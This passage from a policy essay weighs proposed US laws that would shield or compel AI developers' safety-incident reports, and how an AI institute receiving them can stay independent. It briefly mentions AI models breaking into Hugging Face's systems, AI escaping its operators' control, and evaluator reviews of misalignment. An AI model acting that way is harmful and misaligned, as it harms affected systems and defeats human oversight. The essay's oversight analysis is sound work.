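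The RISE Act would probably get more information to doctors and lawyers, but it would not require developers to tell the government anything. It also would not help a developer whose model can break into networks, because a criminal who uses the model isn't a learned professional serving a client.

### Legal protection for certified developers

California's SB 813 would have protected AI developers from certain levels of legal risk if they obtained voluntary certification from an independent panel that they met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight*, the bill did not pass the legislature in 2025, but Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit behind it, planned to try again. Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, expected a refined version in California in 2026, with changes to the type of legal protection, and similar bills in two other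 states.

A developer would have to show the panel its safety work, so certification could draw out more information. But that information would go to the panel rather than to government, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm. Much would depend on how strict the panels were, because developers would have reason to choose the most lenient one.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

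In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill also relies on outside verifiers, but large developers would have to hire them, and the immunity would go to the verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Trahan's office describes the verifiers as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited", though the developer could still face those claims.

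The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its current budget. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours for imminent dangers, the same deadlines as in California. The maximum fine would be much higher than California's, at $1 million per day.

State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports and could sue to enforce the act. The draft could therefore send a developer's report straight to officials who might punish the developer, whereas NASA keeps a pilot's report from such officials. Trahan's office lists no limit on how attorneys general could use the reports. The draft would also displace state laws on AI development, including SB 53, for three years. If Congress did this without copying California's public-records exemption, developers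 would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions to keep their incident reports private.

The draft would extend one established protection, CISA 2015, through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers that share data about hacking threats would be protected for nine more years, but the act would still not cover biology results.

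Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and that three of its four kinds of critical safety incident don't require any harm. The attempted theft of model weights described in the last section, which California's law doesn't cover because nobody was hurt, would probably count as one. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, adds that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

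The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The antitrust exemption

Another group of lawmakers wants to let AI companies cooperate with one another on security without breaking antitrust law. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption in June 2026 as an amendment to a House bill. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, offered nearly the same text in July as a Senate amendment to the annual defense bill, and then as a separate bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation.

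The exemption would cover exchanges of information or assistance about specified risks. These include AI that substantially helps someone build a biological or cyber weapon, AI that escapes its operators' control, and theft of a model by China or another listed country. Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. A company that was sued would have to prove both.

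The boldest clause would allow the kind of joint pause that seemed risky under the Sherman Act. Companies could agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting the release" of AI, or its training or use, if they first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the proposed limits. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would have them notify the FTC as well.

This notice is the closest thing in these proposals to a protected safety report. Officials could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order stopping anticompetitive conduct, and they would have to withhold it from FOIA requesters. So under Latta's version, if a company told the FTC in a notice that its model was dangerous, the FTC could not use that notice to build a deception case. But the notice would go to antitrust officials, not to an AI institute, and a company would send one only if it planned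 to restrict AI together with a competitor.

Companies also could not be sure of the exemption, because it would give no immunity if the attorney general determined that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". For example, two developers could give proper notice, delay their models for three months and then learn that the government objected.

| Proposal | Protection for a report to government | Protection for sharing information | Protection for the underlying conduct |
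|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | None | None | Immunity for errors in professional use |
| SB 813 | None described | None described | Some protection for certified developers |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 | None in the sponsors' summary | Renewal of CISA 2015 for hacking threats | None for developers |
| Antitrust exemption | Only for notices of a joint delay | Exchanges about specified AI risks | Joint delays, after notice |

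### The supporters' case

Supporters of all these protections argue that the law discourages useful activity. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability is slowing the responsible use of AI in medicine, law and other professions, and professionals can't judge a product without knowing its limits. Lummis's bill therefore offers developers legal certainty in exchange for disclosing those limits. Freedman told Axios that certification would not remove all risk but would produce "a system of less risk than the industry standard".

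The sponsors of the antitrust exemption are concerned about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies have been accused of doing this. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that developers spot such attacks first but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors. It adds that the law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. Senator Banks's office (2026) calls the exemption "narrowly tailored".

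Like Felstead, the legal publication Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter cautious companies. Just Security, another legal publication, adds that competition leaves companies less time to build safeguards because each fears falling behind if it waits.

These arguments are plausible, and the pollution studies give some evidence that immunity increases reporting. But the arguments support different laws. A company that fears a journalist's FOIA request needs confidentiality, and giving it immunity from injury lawsuits would sacrifice a lot to solve that problem.

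Consider again the developer whose model could guide untrained people through growing a virus. Suppose it tells CAISSI that two safeguards failed and releases the model with weak repairs, and someone then uses it to start an outbreak. Congress could have protected the company in two ways. A "reporting bill" would exempt the company's report from FOIA and make it inadmissible in court, but the victims' families could still sue and prove their case with the original test records and the engineers' testimony. An "immunity bill" would bar the families from suing, because the company had reported the failures.

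### Bessent's refusal to absolve developers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI labs in a CNBC interview in September 2026, saying the government could not tell them "we absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). A researcher at Anthropic had just warned of up to a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Bessent said that asking for a shield while issuing such warnings was "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

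He was right to reject an immunity bill on these grounds. A developer decides how carefully to test a model and when to release it, and has less reason to be careful if it doesn't have to pay for the harm the model causes. The families would also bear the harm from a decision they had no part in.

Bessent's objection doesn't apply to the reporting bill, which leaves the developer responsible for the outbreak. He blamed OpenAI's management when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a law that kept OpenAI's incident report confidential would not have shifted that blame to anyone else. The administration he serves evidently sees some value in encouraging reports too, since the White House told agencies in December to encourage reporting of cybersecurity incidents.

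Bessent may also have exaggerated what the companies wanted. OpenAI wrote in its June proposal for a federal law that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Bessent added that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". Each lab can slow down alone, but a joint pause is legally risky.

### Teachout's defense of ordinary law

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout objects more broadly to the industry's requests for an antitrust exemption, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. She thinks technology investors got used to special treatment under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. She also says immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to them.

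Teachout argues that the fear of lawsuits prevents harm before anyone sues, because investors avoid companies with large potential liabilities, so a company may never get the money to build a very dangerous product. She says lawsuits also reveal information, citing examples such as failure-to-warn cases that forced drugmakers to disclose risks regulators had missed. She wants many people to be able to enforce the law, including state attorneys general and injured individuals, so that an industry can't escape it by capturing one federal agency.

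This is a strong argument against an immunity bill, which would remove both the deterrent and the lawsuit that might have uncovered more facts. Defenders of immunity usually reply, correctly, that damages come too late in a catastrophe, and no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people. But that is a reason to add safety rules, which Teachout also supports, not to take away the lawsuits.

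Her argument has some force against the reporting bill. If state attorneys general and plaintiffs can't use a company's report, they lose the clearest evidence of what it knew and when. They could still demand the underlying records, as customers can after a data breach, but that takes time and money, and they have to know what to ask for. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting only documents that a company created for the report, as it did in the 2022 law on cyber incidents. A FOIA exemption hurts plaintiffs less, because they can still get the report from the company through a court.

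Teachout also says companies don't need to collude to share safety information. She is mostly right about sharing, as even Felstead's analysis suggests, so that part of the antitrust bill would mainly reduce uncertainty. The clause on joint delays would change the law much more, because it would excuse an agreement that could raise prices or keep a useful product from customers. Teachout fears that big AI companies would use it to form a cartel. But a pause by only one developer would accomplish little if several models could help people make a virus.

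Some Democrats want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat released a draft bill in October to help people harmed by AI bring such lawsuits. Democrats are about to control the Senate, so a broad immunity bill will probably be harder to pass than it would have been in 2025.

### A safe harbor or evidence of care?

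OpenAI rejects blanket safe harbors but leaves open how much protection a company should get for following safety rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this position "a stance rather than a standard". Khan, who analyzed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, wants Congress to specify the standard of care, who may sue, and whether compliance is a safe harbor or only evidence of due care.

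In the outbreak case, that choice could decide who wins. Under a safe harbor, the judge would dismiss the families' suit once the developer showed that it had filed its report and met the law's other requirements. If compliance were only evidence of care, the developer could tell the jury that it had reported the failed safeguards six weeks before release. The families could answer that a careful company would have waited for better repairs, and the jury would decide.

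The second approach gives companies a decent reason to report without excusing carelessness. It offers less certainty, so a cautious lawyer might still advise silence. But a report filed on time is evidence of care, though it shouldn't settle whether the company should have released the model.

Khan is mainly concerned about immunity. She treats audits and disclosure as ways to detect a company's failures, and liability as the way to give those obligations consequences. An immunity bill would improve detection but remove the consequences, while the reporting bill would keep them.

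The reporting bill could make a trial unfair if the developer could show the jury its report to prove that it was careful, but the families couldn't use the same report to prove what the developer knew. Congress could fix this by removing a report's protection once the company offers any part of it in its own defense.

Khan is also wary of the antitrust exemption. She notes that existing cybersecurity protections mostly cover narrow technical facts about attacks. Testing methods and lessons about when to release a model are more commercially sensitive, and companies could use discussions about them to reduce competition or keep out newcomers. She would let companies share threat data but narrowly limit what they may share.

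### Would a duty to report be enough?

Perhaps governments shouldn't offer developers anything. They could instead require reports and fine companies that don't file them, as California and the EU already do. The FRONTIER Act would go further. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

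A duty to disclose could work without any inducement if the fine for concealing a problem were large enough. A fine of F raises the expected cost of silence from p × D to p × (D + F). In the original example, p was 0.2, D was $100 million and the net cost of disclosure was $28 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $200,000 to the $20 million expected cost of silence, so the company would still keep quiet. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to change its decision.

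If the government sought the June draft's maximum fine of $1 million per day, the total would reach the required $40 million after 40 days of concealment. A large fine can therefore deter concealment that is reasonably likely to fail. But if concealment had only a 5% chance of failing, the fine would have to exceed $460 million, or 460 days of fines. A government may struggle to enforce a reporting duty if it can't tell what happens inside a company.

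A reporting duty also works only if lawmakers can define what must be reported. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed the 2022 cyber law, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. She expects similar trouble over terms like "dangerous model behavior". A developer that has released its weights for anyone to download may never learn about incidents. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report catastrophic risks might cover the virus result, but someone would have to decide how much danger triggers the duty.

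A company can meet a clear reporting duty and still tell the government little. It can report that two safeguards failed but leave out that a manager had ignored warnings about them for a month, and officials who don't know about the warnings can't ask for them.

Mandatory reporting is a good answer to the claim that only immunity will get developers to talk. It is a weaker argument against protecting the reports, because governments that compel disclosure usually protect what they receive. Khan herself thinks an incident-reporting law needs confidentiality rules, and she suggests that developers file unredacted versions of their public safety reports with a regulator. Industry also worries about confidentiality. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the data-sharing requirements in a bipartisan bill with mandatory audits "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and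 private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Protection can also make a duty to report easier to enforce. Suppose the reporting bill cut the developer's expected legal costs by $5 million. That alone would not persuade the developer in the original example to report voluntarily, but it would lower the fine needed to change its decision from $40 million to $15 million. At $1 million per day, the developer would then have reason to report if it expected to hide the problem for more than 15 days, instead of 40.

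## Can an AI institute offer protection and stay independent?

A law that protects developers' reports will do little good if the institute that reads them is lenient with the developers. Political scientists call this problem capture, which happens when a public body comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Protecting reports could make capture more or less likely, depending on how Congress writes the law.

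### How protection could weaken an institute

Suppose CAISSI tests the model that can guide people through growing a virus and finds that the developer's repairs barely work. If it publishes that finding, the developer may send a shorter report next time, or none. Only five developers had signed agreements by May 2026, so the institute could lose a fifth of its sources over one harsh paragraph. A manager at the institute who wants early access to the next model might ask the testers to call the repairs "incomplete" rather than say they barely work, and the testers might agree. NASA doesn't have this worry because it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and a pilot who takes offense withholds perhaps one of them.

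Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access, and some have criticized those developers anyway. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its argument about AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So depending on developers for access doesn't always soften an evaluator's findings. But METR's reputation rests on what it publishes, and readers can't see criticism an evaluator decided to leave out.

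Secrecy would make it harder to catch an institute being lenient with developers. The public learned about Southwest's uninspected planes largely because two FAA inspectors took their evidence to Congress. If a law exempted both the developer's report and the institute's reply from FOIA, and no employee spoke up, nobody outside would know that the institute had accepted a bad repair.

A company might also report a fact to stop anyone else from using it. Suppose FTC lawyers suspect the developer of misleading customers, and the developer quickly sends the institute every bad test result it has. Under a rule like the one for pilots' reports, which also covers information derived from them, the FTC might have to prove it got each result from another source.

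It can be difficult to keep protected information from influencing a later case. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran–Contra affair, largely because the trial judge had not made sure that the witnesses against him were unaffected by testimony he had given Congress under a promise of immunity. Millions of people had watched that testimony on television. Far fewer would read a confidential file at an AI institute, but if the file circulated among agencies, the developer's lawyers could also argue that it had influenced the witnesses.

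### How protection could strengthen an institute

The American institute currently negotiates with each developer separately, so a developer can ask for gentler treatment whenever the two revise their agreement. A statute would remove much of that leverage, because the developer would get the same confidentiality however harsh the assessment was, and the institute could not bargain with it.

Protection also gives the institute more room to criticize. In the original disclosure calculation, a protection that cut legal costs by $10 million made disclosure only $2 million cheaper than silence. A developer that expects a blunt public assessment to cost it $5 million in sales will still keep quiet. If the protection cuts legal costs by $15 million, disclosure becomes $7 million cheaper than silence, and the developer will report if it expects the assessment to cost it less than $7 million.

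The institute would still need some goodwill from companies, because a law that protects reports doesn't require anyone to give it access to unreleased models. Congress would have to require that access separately.

### Aviation and AI compared

| Feature | NASA's reporting system | The American AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reporters | Many thousands of pilots, controllers and other workers | Five developers with agreements as of May 2026 |
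| Does removing names hide the reporter? | Usually | Rarely, if the reporter is a company |
| Cost of losing one reporter | Almost nothing | Perhaps a fifth of the sources |
| Can the recipient punish anyone? | No | No |
| Distance from officials who can punish | NASA is separate from the FAA | Its officials reportedly answer to the White House, whose AI task force includes the FTC's chair |
| What outsiders can read | Selected reports, without names | No recent research |
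| Source of the protection | A federal regulation and a published policy | Unpublished agreements and general laws |

Removing names hides who wrote a report when many people could have written it. Suppose each detail in a report rules out half the remaining candidates. It would then take 17 details to identify one pilot among 100,000 (2¹⁷ is 131,072), but only three to identify one developer among five (2³ is 8). A report that a model broke into a well-defended network three weeks before the model's release already contains most of what a rival would need to identify the developer.

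METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise with only four participating developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR named all four, but anyone who follows the industry could probably have identified them without the names.

An institute could better hide which developer reported a hazard by waiting until several had reported it, but then the warning would come late. An AI scheme therefore has to work even when everyone can guess who reported, so it depends more on limiting how people use a report than on hiding its source. Removing names could still help individual employees, since thousands of people work for these companies, though a manager might work out who described a meeting that only six people attended.

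### The institute's move toward the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the institute.

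An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November gave a similar account. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two directors had left since April. One lost the job within days of being hired, and the other resigned after a few months.

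A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. That explanation is reasonable, if incomplete. CAISI helps test models before release, and its findings are more useful if decision-makers hear them quickly. Some people also told the AP that the change could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs.

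Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has, but outsiders would probably not notice while the institute publishes nothing. Political control could also hurt developers. A president might want mild findings about a favored company and harsh ones about a company that had criticized the administration. A developer with a bad test result would have to consider its standing with the White House before telling the institute.

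### Who should receive reports and grant protection?

To copy NASA's position, Congress would need to have reports go to people who neither punish developers nor work closely with those who do. It could create a small office in the legislative branch, which also houses the Government Accountability Office, so that the president could not direct the staff. The Supreme Court held in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that an official Congress can remove may not execute the laws, but receiving and logging reports probably doesn't count as executing them.

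That office would not know much about AI, so it would have to pass the technical contents to CAISSI's testers, who would then know which company had reported. Separating the two offices would still create a neutral record of what the developer sent and when. It would also let Congress find out if CAISSI had ignored a report, which would be hard if CAISSI held the only copy.

The body that receives the reports should not also decide which developers deserve protection. If CAISSI could grant a waiver of sanction, every developer would have a reason to seek favor with its managers, and a friendly manager could excuse a company that had not met the conditions, as an FAA inspector did for Southwest. Congress could instead write the conditions into the statute and have the regulator seeking a penalty decide whether the developer has met them. Because that regulator may be too quick to refuse protection,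 the developer would need a right to appeal to a court.

### What should the protection cover, and when should it end?

Most protections let other people use facts that they learn independently. Whether a regulator may use a report as a lead is a harder question. Keeping a report out of evidence does little to protect the developer if the FTC may read in it that two safeguards failed and then demand the emails about them. But a regulator that is barred from using reports as leads needs a way to show what it already knew. Prosecutors have handled this problem by sealing their evidence before a witness testifies under immunity. A regulator could do the same by filing a dated, sealed list of its evidence with a court whenever it opens an investigation.

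A scheme also has to exclude some conduct. Few people would object to excluding crimes and deliberate violations, but it is harder to decide how to treat incidents that injure someone. ASRS gives no protection to reports of accidents, while the 2022 cyber law keeps reports out of court even when an incident has done serious harm. Congress could deny the waiver to a developer whose model injured someone but still keep the developer's report out of evidence. The report could help any other companies running the same faulty system fix it before anyone else gets hurt.

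The protection for a report could end after some years, or when the developer replaces the model, but secrecy and the limits on using the report as evidence need different treatment. If a report could become evidence in three years, a careful lawyer would treat it as evidence today, because lawsuits over serious injuries can take that long. Publishing the report after three years would do less damage to the company, since its rivals would probably have moved on to newer methods. It would also let outsiders check whether the institute had been too lenient.

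### Who may publish the findings?

Developers' contracts with outside evaluators offer some evidence of how much control companies will give up over what others publish about them. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. METR (2026) says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the test, and that the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

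*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, disclosed that Anthropic had an explicit right to block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The evaluators expected different terms for later work.

By then Anthropic had announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it would give a METR team access much like an employee's and let METR publish the results. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. The team of six can publish without a veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive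 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

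OpenAI announced its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will work inside the company, including METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may tell the public if those limits meaningfully affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of the report.

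Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An AI institute should not accept that restriction. If the developer in the opening example had decided its model was too dangerous to sell, such a restriction would have kept the finding from the public for as long as the model stayed inside the company.

The right to publish is also less useful to an evaluator that can't get the information it needs. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team from Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI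 replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It has also agreed to let Apollo's team publicly explain the limits on its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the arrangement.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a good case for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that when evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they did a good job, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators. An AI institute has the same problem, but if it publishes its evidence, other scientists can notice when it describes a serious failure too gently. Congress could give the institute the final decision on redactions without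 needing developers to agree.

### A sample scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration. It combines one answer to each of these questions, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Choice | Rule in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Who receives reports | An office under Congress stamps the date on each report and passes it to CAISSI. Neither may give it to a regulator without a court order. |
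| Who grants protection | The statute sets the conditions. The regulator seeking a penalty applies them, and the developer can appeal to a court. |
| When the penalty is waived | The failure was inadvertent and injured nobody. The developer contained the danger at once and reported within ten days of when it learned of the problem or should have, before any outsider asked about it. |
| Use of the report | No regulator or court may use the report, or documents written solely for it, against the developer, and no regulator may use it as a lead. Anyone may use older records and facts from other sources. |
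| What is excluded | Neither protection covers crimes, or a developer that knew of a danger and deliberately let the deadline pass. A developer that uses its report in its own defense loses the limits on use. |
| Who may publish | CAISSI publishes its assessment within 90 days, or sooner if people are in danger. The developer may propose redactions, but CAISSI decides and discloses whether they hide anything important. |
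| When protection ends | The report becomes public after three years, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The limits on use do not expire. |

The developer would show its dated receipt only if a regulator brought a case, as a pilot would with a stamped strip from NASA. Only Congress could create the protections, because they would bind state officials and courts as well as federal ones.

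### An honest mistake

Suppose an engineer changes a setting and accidentally turns off the biology safeguard for 3,000 business customers. The developer notices six days later, switches the safeguard back on within the hour and reports the mistake three days after that. Its logs contain no dangerous requests to the model.

The developer has met every condition. It reported nine days after the mistake, so it meets the deadline even if it should have noticed the mistake at once. If a customer complains to the FTC the following spring that the developer had advertised a safeguard that wasn't working, the FTC can investigate but can't impose a penalty. CAISSI tests the repaired safeguard and publishes the results, which embarrasses the developer but may lead its rivals to check their own settings.

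### A known danger, reported just before exposure

In another case, testers tell their managers on March 2 that an AI agent sometimes copies customers' passwords into files that other customers can read. The managers release the agent anyway. On June 9 a journalist emails the company to ask about the passwords, and on June 10 the company files a report.

This developer gets no protection, because it knew about the danger, deliberately let the March deadline pass and reported only after an outsider had asked. The FTC can demand the managers' emails from March, and once those show what the managers knew, a court can order the release of the report too.

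A more forgiving rule would encourage other companies to wait. Suppose a developer faces the same 20% chance of exposure as in the earlier calculation and could always claim the protection just before exposure. If protected disclosure costs $18 million, waiting would cost the developer only $3.6 million on average (0.2 × $18 million), so it would have little reason to report in March.

The illustration works less well if the managers put nothing in writing, because they could claim in June that they had only just heard about the passwords. The words "or should have" help, since the agent's logs would show the copying. But proving what the managers knew might depend on a tester willing to testify.

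### A disclosure after people were hurt

Finally, suppose a city uses a developer's agent to run its water treatment plant. The agent misreads a sensor and adds far too much chlorine, and 40 people go to the hospital. The developer learns of this the next morning and files a report that afternoon, explaining that its engineers had seen the agent misread a similar sensor in a test but had thought the problem was rare.

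The developer acted quickly, but it loses the waiver because people were hurt. A regulator can fine it, and all 40 can sue. None of them can show the report to a jury, but they can use the engineers' original test records and question the engineers under oath. It is uncertain whether the developer would still write such a frank report, since the rule on evidence is the only protection it has left. A duty to report would help, because an incident that puts 40 people in the hospital is hard to hide.

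The victims also need to know which records to ask for. In air-crash cases, courts may not admit the NTSB's final report, including its conclusion about the cause, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports. CAISSI could adopt a similar compromise by publishing the results of its own tests on the agent, which courts could admit while excluding anything taken from the developer's report. If CAISSI reproduced the sensor mistake within a week, other cities could switch off their agents, and the victims' lawyers would know to ask for the earlier test.
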